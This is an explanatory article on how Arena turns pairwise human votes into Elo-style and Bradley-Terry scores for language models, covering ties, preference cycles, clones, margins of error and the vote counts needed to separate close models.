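# How Valid Are Elo-Style Rankings of Language Models from Human Votes?

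## How do human votes become a ranking of language models?

Some of the best-known rankings of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are based on votes by ordinary users. A person types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the person picks the better answer. A statistical procedure then turns many such votes into one score per model. The scores look like chess ratings, and people often call them Elo ratings after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the chess system.

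The largest platform of this kind is Arena. LMSYS, a research group with members at UC Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego, opened it in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. By Arena's own count, its leaderboard for text conversations covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes by November 22, 2026 (Arena, 2026). Its founders set out their methods in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which already described the leaderboard as one of the most referenced in the field and widely cited by leading developers.

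### One battle

*Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update LMSYS published in December 2023, includes a few sample questions from users. One user requested a short scene from a novel in which a lamia, a kind of snake-woman, coils around a wisecracking adventurer. Arena draws two models, sends the request to both, and shows the two scenes side by side as A and B. The user may continue the conversation with both models before choosing one of four verdicts: A is better, B is better, "tie", or "both are bad". A vote for A or for B is a decisive vote. After the vote, Arena reveals the models' names and sends the next question to a newly drawn pair, as its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains.

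The whole sequence of question, two answers and vote is a battle. All the battles between the same two models make up a matchup.

The anonymity matters because a user who knew that answer B came from a favourite company might vote for the company. Arena also lets users choose two named models to compare, but it excludes those votes from the ranking, according to its *FAQ*. Users can still ask an anonymous model who made it, so Arena uses a classifier to find and discard conversations in which the user was trying to identify the model. These accounted for less than 4% of votes when Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) recorded the filter in July 2025. A second filter reduces the number of votes on questions that many people paste in word for word, and removes about 10% of all votes.

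Nobody tells voters what "better" means. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten partly because they saw little hope of getting so many users to apply one grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. Voters are unpaid, and LMArena has told them that everyone votes differently, that this is fine, and that they don't need to vote when unsure.

Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats, a tenth of which it turns into battles partway through. In these battles, users can vote only for A or B, and skipping leaves no vote. Arena found two biases in these votes, one in favour of the answer on the left and one in favour of models from the same company as the model that had been answering so far, and it added terms to the calculation to account for both.

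### Why ask people at all

The older way to compare models is a fixed test with an answer key, such as a set of multiple-choice questions. It is cheap, and anyone can repeat it. But much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as the request for a scene with a lamia, has no answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS's launch post, says it is very hard to write a program that grades open-ended answers.

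Fixed tests also become less reliable over time. Their questions circulate on the web and enter the training data of later models, so a high score may reflect memorization of the test. This problem, called contamination, is a main reason Chiang and colleagues give for preferring live questions, which users make up on the spot and no developer can have seen in advance, at least not in exactly that form.

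When it designed the platform, LMSYS also required the ranking method to handle many models even when most pairs have few battles or none, to place a new model after relatively few votes, and to produce a single order in which any two models are either tied or one is above the other. The method will produce such an order even if users' preferences don't fall into one.

### Elo: update after every game

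Chess had a ready-made method that seemed to fit. Every player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which describes a similar voting platform for generative models, works through an example: a model at 1200 facing a model at 1100 has an expected score of about 0.64. After the game, A's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

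$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is the actual score and $K$ scales each rating change. In a copy of the original leaderboard code on Hugging Face, $K$ is 4 and every model starts at 1000. If the 1200 model beats the 1100 model, it gains 4 × (1 − 0.64), or about 1.4 points. If it loses, it drops about 2.6 points. If they tie, it drops a little over half a point, because a tie counts as 0.5 and its expected score was 0.64. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

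LMSYS published its first table on May 3, 2023, about a week after the platform opened. The table ranked nine models using 4,700 votes. LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B was first with a rating of 1169, and StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B was last with 858.

Elo's method suits people whose skill changes over time, because recent games count more than old ones and a player's rating follows their form. This caused trouble with language models, because the ratings depend on the order in which battles enter the calculation, and LMSYS found that they varied considerably. It tried to tune $K$ to keep scores steady while still letting new models rise quickly, and settled on running the calculation a thousand times over shuffled votes. That steadied the scores, but their margins of error were too wide.

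### Bradley-Terry: fit all the votes at once

In December 2023 LMSYS replaced Elo's updating rule with the Bradley-Terry model, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) credits to Zermelo in 1929 and Bradley and Terry in 1952. LMSYS had two reasons for the change. It had every vote in one place, whereas a chess federation has to update ratings as results come in from around the world. And most language models do not change after release, so their ratings don't need to track changes in performance.

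The model gives each competitor $i$ one fixed strength $\theta_i$ and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference of strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Apart from the units, this is the same curve as Elo's expected score. What differs is how the strengths come out of the data. The Bradley-Terry fit takes all the votes together and looks for the set of strengths under which the votes that people actually cast would have been most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. In symbols, with $y = 1$ when $i$ wins, $y = 0$ when $j$ wins and $p$ for the probability above, the fit maximises

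$$\sum_{\text{battles}} \big[\, y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p) \,\big]$$

Suppose, for example, that there are only two models and that A has won 64 of their 100 battles. The observed sequence of results would be about 53 times more probable if A had a 64% chance of winning each battle than if the two models were equally strong, and no other chance of winning would make it as probable. So the fitted difference in strength is the one that corresponds to a 64% chance.

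Suppose a third model, C, has been compared only with B and has lost 64 times in 100. The odds of A beating B are 1.78 to 1, and so are the odds of B beating C. The method multiplies these to estimate odds of 3.16 to 1 that A beats C, or a 76% chance, even though A and C have never been compared. This kind of inference makes a leaderboard of 427 models feasible, because they form 90,951 possible matchups, and a model that Arena has retired will not be compared with this month's new models unless Arena brings it back. If A and C are later compared and A wins only 60% of the time, no set of three strengths can reproduce all three results, so the method finds strengths that fit them approximately. In the plain version of the method, each model's total of predicted wins still equals its total of actual wins, even where the predictions for individual matchups are off.

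Because the method assumes that models stay the same, LMSYS began to rate the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 separately, having previously pooled their votes. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS suggested that users might really prefer the older version, that the mix of users and questions might have shifted over the summer, or that the older version might have benefited because it was withdrawn before newer rivals arrived. To find out, LMSYS put the March version back on the platform, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. The episode suggests that a score depends on the voting period and the set of opponents as well as on the model.

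Two details of the fit affect every score on the leaderboard. The first is how it handles ties. The formula doesn't allow for ties, so the fit counts each one as half a win for each model. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes this convention as splitting a tied battle into two rows of half weight, one with each model as the winner. The original code treats "both are bad" votes the same way, so two excellent answers that tie have the same effect on the scores as two useless ones.

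Arena also weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of its kind occur. Without this correction, the most frequent matchups would dominate the fit, because popular and long-serving models appear in far more battles than others. The weighting makes the margins of error somewhat wider, as Arena noted when it improved the scheme in July 2025.

### What a score means

The strengths $\theta$ are small numbers around zero. Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1000 to make them look familiar, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". The multiplier is 400 for strengths in base-10 logarithms, which the original code uses, and 400 divided by ln 10, or about 174, for the natural logarithms in the formula above. The result is the Arena score, a Bradley-Terry strength on the Elo scale.

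The 1000 is arbitrary. Adding 500 points to every model's score would change neither the differences between models nor the predicted results. The votes alone therefore cannot determine where the scale sits, so researchers have to choose. Chiang and colleagues set the strength of one model to zero. The original leaderboard code fixes LLaMA-13B, an early open model, at 800 and scores the others relative to it. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks models by the physical objects they design, uses scores that average 1000. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* adds 1500 where Arena adds 1000.

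So a score of 1500 means nothing by itself, and scores from separate fits should not be subtracted from each other, as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) states explicitly. This mistake is easy to make with Arena, which runs separate leaderboards for different kinds of work. In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a score of 1526 on the text leaderboard, where it ranked first, and 1768 on the leaderboard for building web pages, where it ranked fourth. The higher score does not show that the model is better at building web pages than at conversation.

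Within one leaderboard, a difference converts directly into a chance of winning:

| Lead in points | Odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.02 to 1 | 50.6% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

Because a tie counts as half a win, "chance of winning" here means the expected share of the points. A model could get a 64% share from 64 wins and 36 losses, or from 50 wins, 28 ties and 22 losses.

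People used to exam scores tend to overestimate the importance of gaps between Elo-style ratings. When one model leads another by 50 points, the weaker model still wins about three battles in seven.

### The margin of error

Arena prints a margin next to each score, such as ±5, to show its confidence interval, the range of scores compatible with the votes. Different users asking other questions would have produced a slightly different score, and the interval estimates how much the score would vary by chance. Analysts usually use a 95% interval, which means that if they repeatedly collected new votes in the same way and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of votes would give.

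For its first two years, the platform calculated the intervals with a method called the bootstrap. The program drew a random sample of battles from the record, equal in size to the full record and with repeats allowed, then refitted all the scores. It did this many times, and the spread of the results gave the interval. In July 2025, Arena switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation.

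*Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of the software package that now computes the leaderboards, includes a worked example using votes released the same month. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first with a score of 1124 and a 95% interval from about 1118 to 1131. An earlier preview of the same model scores 1098, and its interval, from 1082 to 1114, is two and a half times as wide. Other things being equal, a model with more battles has a narrower interval.

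The interval accounts only for chance. If all the voters shared a bias, such as one toward long answers, more votes would narrow the interval, but the score would still be biased.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

The platform left LMSYS in 2025 and became a company that makes money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. It still collects votes and ranks models with a Bradley-Terry fit. Vicuna-13B, which ranked first in May 2023, was 393rd of 427 models on November 22, 2026, and StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B was last both times.

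*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's results on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gave the leaders' margins and vote counts for November 9 to 15, 2026. The last column of the table has the scores from Arena's own page a week later.

| Model | Developer | Score, mid-November | Votes | Score, November 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1526 ±10 | 4,273 | 1527 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1522 ±5 | 20,779 | 1520 |
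| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | not yet listed | | 1512 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 1511 ±6 | 12,696 | 1512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1507 ±6 | 15,793 | 1507 |

Carbon led Argon by 4 points in mid-November, which gives it a 50.6% chance of winning a battle between them, and by 7 points a week later, which gives it a 51.0% chance. The mid-November intervals were 1516 to 1536 for Carbon and 1517 to 1527 for Argon, so Argon's lies entirely inside Carbon's. Arena gives every model its own rank but also prints a rank spread, the best and worst rank the model could hold given all the models' intervals. By that measure, the two are tied. The gaps further down are just as small. The fifteenth model on November 22 had a score of 1493, which gives it an estimated 45% chance of beating the first.

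Anyone acting on Carbon's first place needs the score to be precise, meaning that Carbon would still lead after another ten thousand votes. A precise score can still describe the votes poorly. For example, Carbon might win among people who ask for stories and lose among people who ask for code, and a single score would average the two groups and describe neither accurately. Even a score that is precise and describes the votes faithfully can mislead if voters chose longer, friendlier or more confident answers over correct ones.

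## Is one number per model a fair summary of the votes?

A score can misrepresent the votes no matter how many there are. The formula may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which votes arrived, or may be unable to represent a pattern in the votes. Under Elo's updating rule, which LMSYS used until December 2023, reversing the order of just two votes can change the scores.

### The same votes in a different order

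Suppose models A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins one of their two battles. If A wins first, it rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. A is now the favourite, so B gains more than 16 points by winning the second battle and finishes at 1001.5, with A at 998.5. If B wins first, the final ratings are swapped. The votes are evenly split in both cases, but the model that won last finishes ahead.

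A smaller K reduces the effect. With K = 4, the value in LMSYS's code, the final gap is less than 0.05 points instead of 3. But ratings then take more battles to move from their starting value to an accurate one.

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues measured both effects in *Elo Uncovered* (2023). They simulated 1,000 battles between two models, giving the better one a 51%, 55% or 60% chance of winning each battle, then reshuffled the order of the results up to 10,000 times. The ratings were stable at 60%, but near 50% the two models' ratings kept crossing within a single sequence, and a larger K made this worse. Averaging over at least 100 shuffled orders stabilized the ratings.

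Human votes on 400 questions showed the same pattern. Flan-T5-XXL beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL in 64% of decisive votes, and their order held across the settings. Two versions of another model, Dolly, split the votes 51 to 49. Their ratings varied widely when calculated from a single pass through the votes, and settled only after averaging over 100 orders with a fairly small K.

Boubdir and colleagues also reported failures of transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In one simulation, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. With K = 1, B and C finished in the wrong order, with C at 1361 and B at 1343, even after averaging over 100 orderings of the battles. With K = 16, B finished about 8 points ahead. The simulated models had a consistent order, so the error probably arose because Elo ratings adjust slowly when K is small. B lost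 points directly to A, whereas C could lose points only to B, and at K = 1 the battles ended before C's rating had fallen below B's.

They advised averaging over 100 or more orders. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 1,000 orders were not enough. In its 2024 preprint, two runs of 10,000 shuffles each on the same votes ranked two of the models differently.

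The Bradley-Terry fit doesn't depend on the order of the battles, because it adds up one term per battle and a sum is the same in any order. A and B with one win each therefore get equal strengths. There is also no K to choose.

The fit still assumes that models never change, treats a tie as half a win, and gives each model a single strength regardless of its opponent. It also doesn't adjust for near-copies among the questions or models in the record.

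### What a tie means

A model with 50 wins, 28 ties and 22 losses against another leads it by 100 points when each tie counts as half a win. Dropping the ties raises the lead to 143 points. This choice can change the order of models on a leaderboard because some pairs tie more often than others, though it cannot change which model is ahead in a single matchup.

Statisticians have had formulas for ties since the 1960s. One, by Rao and Kupper, assumes that a voter notices a difference between two answers only when it exceeds some threshold $\eta$:

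$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j - \eta)}}$$

The chance that $j$ wins has the same form with the models swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. Ties are therefore most likely between models of similar strength. A formula by Davidson has the same property.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* tested both formulas on 1.37 million Arena votes covering 129 models, of which 20.4% were ties. Both predicted ties poorly when every matchup shared one threshold. The researchers then gave each matchup its own threshold, the sum of a contribution from each model. They describe the improvement as "two orders of magnitude", but they measured it on the same votes they used to fit the formula.

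Thresholds that vary between matchups still capture something real about ties in data held back from the fit, but the gain is much smaller. When the researchers fitted Rao and Kupper's formula to 90% of the data and predicted the rest, the typical error in the number of ties per matchup fell from 67 to 32 with ten tie parameters per model. With twenty, it rose back to 66, a sign that the formula had begun to fit noise. The ten-parameter version also halved the error on wins but raised the error on losses by a third.

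Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, doubt that a tie gives much information about the two models. They used three sets of Arena votes, from text conversations, web search and questions about images, in which 30% to 40% of battles were ties. They went through each set in chronological order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. In a second run, they still predicted ties but did not update the ratings after them.

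Skipping those updates improved the predictions. In relative terms, accuracy rose by 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The last two rating systems also track how uncertain each rating is. For Bradley-Terry on the web-search votes, the share of correct predictions rose from 46.3% to 47.3%, a small gain, but one made after discarding about a third of the data. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not improve the predictions.

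To see where ties come from, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. If both models name the capital of France correctly, a voter has little reason to prefer either. The gap between the models' ratings hardly affected how often they tied. Only the tenth of battles with the widest gaps had fewer ties, and only by 4% to 11%.

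This is a problem for Rao and Kupper's formula and Davidson's, which both treat closeness in strength as the main cause of ties. It is also a problem for the half-win convention, which moves two models' scores closer together each time they tie on an easy question. But Tang and colleagues used a version of Bradley-Terry that updates after every battle, while Arena fits all its votes together, so their experiment does not show that dropping ties would improve Arena's scores.

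### When preferences run in a circle

Suppose voters prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 60 to 40. No set of three strengths can reproduce this, because A would have to be stronger than B, B stronger than C, and C stronger than A. With equal numbers of battles, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same strength and predicts a 50 to 50 split in every matchup instead of 60 to 40.

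Votes can form such a cycle even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that this is a long-established result in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences.

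Real votes on language models contain cycles. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) gives an example from Arena's votes on image questions: Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper calls such cycles "quite common" in preference data.

The Daynauth preprint lists 393 three-model cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) in about 245,000 early Arena battles among 57 models. That is about 1.3% of the 29,260 possible trios, though the share among trios with complete results is higher if some pairs never met. In a smaller dataset called SLAM, with 11 models and 2,858 battles, 19 of the 165 trios (11.5%) formed cycles. Random voting would have produced cycles in about a quarter of the trios in each dataset.

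Voters were therefore far from random, but the counts do not show which cycles are real and which arose by chance. SLAM has only about 52 battles per matchup. A model that voters prefer 53% of the time will lose more than a quarter of matchups that short, and one such reversal can create a cycle. These chance reversals alone may explain the higher rate of cycles in SLAM.

Language models used as judges in place of human voters also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on trios of answers to the same question and reports cycle rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates measure one judge's consistency, so they are not directly comparable with cycle rates in the pooled votes of many people.

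Cycles might matter less at the top. In every dataset that Gharat and colleagues tested, one model beat all the others head to head, making it what social choice theorists call a Condorcet winner. In the image votes, this winner was an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the cycle among lower-ranked models did not put first place in doubt.

However, the Bradley-Terry fit does not always put the Condorcet winner first. When every matchup has the same number of battles, it ranks models by their average share of points. Suppose X beats both Y and Z with 51% of the votes, while Y beats Z with 90%. X averages 51% and Y averages almost 70%, so Y comes first even though voters slightly prefer X to Y. Someone choosing between X and Y would do better to look at their matchup than at their scores.

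### Near-copies of models and questions

A model's score averages over opponents and questions, so it can also change when someone adds near-identical copies of either, which researchers call clones. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) informally defines a clone as an agent that mimics another on every task and leaves the relative ranking of all the others unchanged.

In the cycle of A, B and C, all three models have equal scores. If C's developer releases a second version that behaves just like the first, A faces two opponents that beat it 60% of the time, and B faces two that it beats 60% of the time. With equal numbers of battles in every matchup, the fit moves B up by about 17 points and A down by about 17. B then leads A by about 35 points, although voters still prefer A to B by 60 to 40. The clone has a large effect here because there are only four models, and its effect would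 be much smaller on a leaderboard of hundreds. If the original votes had followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, adding the clone would not have changed the score gaps between A, B and C.

Asking one kind of question more often can shift scores even without a cycle. If A wins 60% of battles on story requests, B wins 60% of battles on coding requests, and users make both equally often, the two models have equal scores. If story requests grow to three quarters of the total, A wins 55% of battles overall and leads by 35 points. Arena's filter reduces the weight of questions that many people paste in word for word, but not of story requests that are worded differently.

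Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens when developers try to raise such a score in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Each model had a level of competence in several unrelated skills, and each question called on a mixture of them. Each step added a new model that would rank first under the rating method in use. Under Elo, successive models improved mainly in whichever skill was most common among the initial questions. An Elo-style rating reflects average performance, so the quickest way to raise it is to get better at what the average question requires.

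The trend was stronger when the simulation also added new questions chosen for how well they separated the models, a common way to select test questions. Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a simulation because they could not repeat the development of real models at scale. The simulation demonstrates an incentive but does not show how far actual developers have followed it.

Their remedy comes from game theory. Balduzzi and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, had proposed treating evaluation as a game in which one player picks an agent and the other picks a task, trying to make the agent do badly. This method, called Nash averaging, rates agents and tasks by how they perform at the game's equilibrium, a mix of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

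Adding copies of an opponent doesn't change a model's rating against the equilibrium mix, because the copies and the original split the weight the original had. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player at equilibrium chooses each option a third of the time. If a second, identical scissors option is added, the two scissors options share that third, and rock and paper each keep theirs.

Liu and colleagues extended the game to three players because comparing two language models on a question requires one player to pick the question and two to pick the models. One model player, the king, scores when its model's answer is preferred, and the other, the rebel, scores when the king loses. The question player scores when the answers differ clearly in quality. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching from its equilibrium strategy to that model.

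Such a game can have many equilibria. The usual way of choosing one is to spread the choices as evenly as possible, but adding copies of an option changes the result. If a player has option A and nine copies of option B, an even spread gives B nine tenths of the weight. Liu and colleagues measured evenness in a way that counts all nine copies as one option. In simulation, models developed to raise these ratings kept a broader range of skills. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that also ignores copies and works for any number of players.

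*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that a method that ignores copies of a task cannot mark a task as important, and that Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks out of many. If most users want help with emails, a person choosing a general assistant may well want emails to count for more than a rare kind of puzzle. Whether repetition is a bias or useful information depends on what the reader wants the ranking for. There is also a practical difficulty, because Liu and colleagues needed a preference for every question and pair of models. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and warned that it might favour its own answers.

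### Four methods on the same votes

Daynauth and colleagues compared Elo and Bradley-Terry with two other methods. Glicko, also from chess, is like Elo but gives each player a second number, the rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is and shrinks as the player completes more games. A rating moves more when its deviation is large, and a result counts for less when the opponent's deviation is large. In the Markov chain method, a simulated walker repeatedly picks a past battle involving the current model and moves to, or stays with, the winner 80% of the time. Models where the walker spends more time rank higher.

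The tests used the Arena and SLAM data described above. The number of battles per model was very uneven in the Arena data, ranging from 954 to 30,416, while in SLAM it ranged only from 501 to 529. One test measured how often the final ranking kept the order of trios in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third. Another fitted each method to three quarters of the battles, predicted the number of wins in the rest, and scored the predictions with F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

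| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Accuracy, Arena | Accuracy, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The ranking methods predict equally well when the battles are balanced. On the uneven Arena data, Bradley-Terry best preserves the order within groups of three models, but it predicts less accurately than Elo or Glicko. Daynauth and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to Bradley-Terry overestimating very strong models. For GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, Bradley-Terry's accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.95 for Elo and 0.96 for Glicko.

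One study recommends Glicko for large, uneven datasets, although Elo's predictions were slightly more accurate. Elo's accuracy varied widely with K, whereas Glicko's stayed steady across a hundred settings. Glicko's deviation also keeps a new model from ranking too high because of a few early wins. Arena instead leaves an uncertain score unchanged and prints a wide interval next to it.

The case for Glicko is weaker than this comparison alone suggests. Glicko kept the order of only 56.5% of trios in the Arena data. When Tang and colleagues predicted battles one at a time, Glicko-2, Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill performed about equally well, and Elo came last, a median of 3.6 percentage points behind. The two studies used different votes and different measures of accuracy, so it is still unclear which method predicts best.

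### How much the formula changes the ranking

Daynauth and colleagues also measured how closely the rankings agreed, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. On the balanced SLAM data, the correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99. On the Arena data, they ranged from 0.74, between Elo and the Markov chain, to 0.94, between Elo and Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry and Glicko had a correlation of 0.81. Ranking models by the share of battles they won gave a correlation of 0.91 with Bradley-Terry.

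Variants of the Bradley-Terry approach differ much less. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* compared 30 formulas, including plain Bradley-Terry with and without ties, and found that their rankings had correlations between 0.96 and 1 on Kendall's measure, which is stricter. At 0.96, two formulas disagree about the order of about 2% of pairs, or 165 of the 8,256 possible pairs among 129 models. How a formula treated ties affected the order less than whether it included a term that lets the amount of random variation differ between pairs of models.

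In September 2024, the disagreements were mostly in the lower ranks, and the top models kept their places under every formula compared. On November 22, 2026, only 34 points separated the first and fifteenth models on Arena's text leaderboard, so a change of formula that moved scores by a few points could now reorder the top as well.

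## How many votes does it take to separate two models?

Establishing a 1-point gap between two models on Arena's leaderboard takes 2,500 times as many votes as establishing a 50-point gap. The calculation is the same one pollsters use for a two-candidate election, except that this one also converts vote shares into points.

### From vote shares to points

Suppose $n$ people each compare model A with model B and name a winner, and the two models are almost equally strong. A's share of the votes varies by chance, as the share of heads does when someone tosses a coin $n$ times. The typical size of this chance error is called the standard error. For a vote share $p$ near one half, it is

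$$\text{SE}(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 votes, A's share is typically off by about 5 percentage points.

A's lead in points is $400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$. Near an even split, each extra percentage point of vote share adds about 6.95 points to the lead, so a whole unit of $p$ corresponds to 695 points. The standard error of the lead is therefore

$$\text{SE}(\text{lead}) \approx 695 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

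A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the margin is about $681/\sqrt{n}$ points. Halving it takes four times as many votes. The margin is ±68 points with 100 votes and ±6.8 with 10,000.

The interval excludes zero only if the margin is smaller than the gap $d$. Setting the two equal gives $n = (681/d)^2$, which is the third column below.

| Gap in points | Winner's share | Decisive votes for the margin to equal the gap | For an 80% chance of detecting the gap | For a 90% chance |
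|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 | 380 | 510 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 | 2,370 | 3,170 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 | 12,700 |
| 4 | 50.6% | 29,000 | 59,000 | 79,000 |

The vote counts in the third column are too low to separate two models reliably. If the true gap is 10 points and the margin is also 10, the estimated gap will be below 10 about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. For an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero, the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96. The number of votes needed grows with the square of that figure, so it roughly doubles.

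Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the same rule in terms of vote shares. A 90% chance of detecting a difference between two models requires about $2.63/\delta^2$ decisive votes, where $\delta$ is the difference between the winner's share and one half. Lee applied the rule to 34 matchups from Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each. In half of them, the winner took 82% or more, so 26 votes would have been enough. In six, the winner took 60% or less, and a typical matchup in this group needed about 500 votes.

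Close matchups are much more common at the top of the current leaderboard. A 60% share means a lead of 70 points, and in mid-November 2026 the top 71 models in Arena's table were all within 70 points of the leader. Almost any matchup among them would be a near-tie by Lee's standard.

Lee recommends estimating the gap from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes before deciding how many votes to collect. For close models, a pilot that small gives little guidance. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies that 731 votes are needed. But the 95% interval around that 56% runs from about 42% to 70%, so the true gap could be zero or large enough to detect with fewer than 100 votes.

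Lee's warning that an inconclusive result doesn't show two models are equal is more useful. If a test puts one model ahead by 5 points with a margin of ±20, a lead of 25 points is also compatible with the votes.

### Comparing models that rarely meet

The table assumes the two models battle each other directly. On Arena they mostly battle other models, and the gap is estimated from those results. Suppose each model has $m$ battles against opponents of similar strength whose scores are already known precisely. Each model's score then has a standard error of $347/\sqrt{m}$. The two errors are independent, so the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or $491/\sqrt{m}$.

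When two models are compared through a common pool of opponents, matching the precision of $n$ direct battles takes $2n$ battles for each model, or $4n$ in total. A 10-point gap that needs 4,600 direct battles needs about 9,300 per model through the pool. Each of those battles also helps estimate the opponent's rating. A platform ranking hundreds of models could not practically collect thousands of direct battles for every pair.

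Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points in mid-November, with margins of error of ±10 and ±5. The margin of error for the gap is about $\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2}$, or 11 points, so Carbon's lead was 4 ± 11. Reducing that margin to 4 would take about 58,000 votes for each model, far more than either had.

### How the formula compares with published margins

If the opponents' scores are precise, $681/\sqrt{n}$ is also the margin of a single model's score. The table compares it with the early September margins reported by 凤凰网 and the mid-November margins from Arena's own list.

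| Model | Date | Votes | Margin by the formula | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 2,906 | ±12.6 | ±11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 4,273 | ±10.4 | ±10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | November | 20,779 | ±4.7 | ±5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 27,189 | ±4.1 | ±5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | September | 72,099 | ±2.5 | ±4 |
| Google model ranked 21st | November | 132,181 | ±1.9 | ±3 |

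The formula is slightly pessimistic for models with few votes and too optimistic for models with many.

Ties probably explain the first discrepancy. Arena's list without ties includes 15,792 of Argon's 20,779 votes, or 76%. A tie counts as half a win, which is close to the expected result between similar models, so it adds less variation than a win or a loss. With 24% ties, the margin falls to about $594/\sqrt{n}$. This gives ±11.0 for Fable 5.1, which is consistent with the published figure, but ±2.2 for Opus 4.6, where the published margin is ±4.

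Leaving out ties would not make models easier to separate. Without them, Carbon's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 19 points to 24, but its margin of error also grows, from ±10 to ±13. The table of required votes therefore counts only decisive votes, and a platform where 76% of votes are decisive needs about 1.3 battles to get one.

For models with many votes, another source of error must be widening the intervals. It may be unequal opponents, because when one model is much stronger, the result is more predictable and each vote provides less information. Reaching the same precision takes 37% more votes at a gap of 200 points than between equal models, and three times as many at 400 points.

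The extra weight that Arena gives to rare kinds of battle also widens the intervals. Suppose a model has 9,000 battles against one group of opponents and 1,000 against another, and the fit weights the two groups equally. The smaller group's result then gets the weight of 5,000 battles, though it has the chance error of only 1,000. The 10,000 votes are therefore only as precise as 3,600 evenly spread ones, and the margin rises from ±6.8 to ±11.3.

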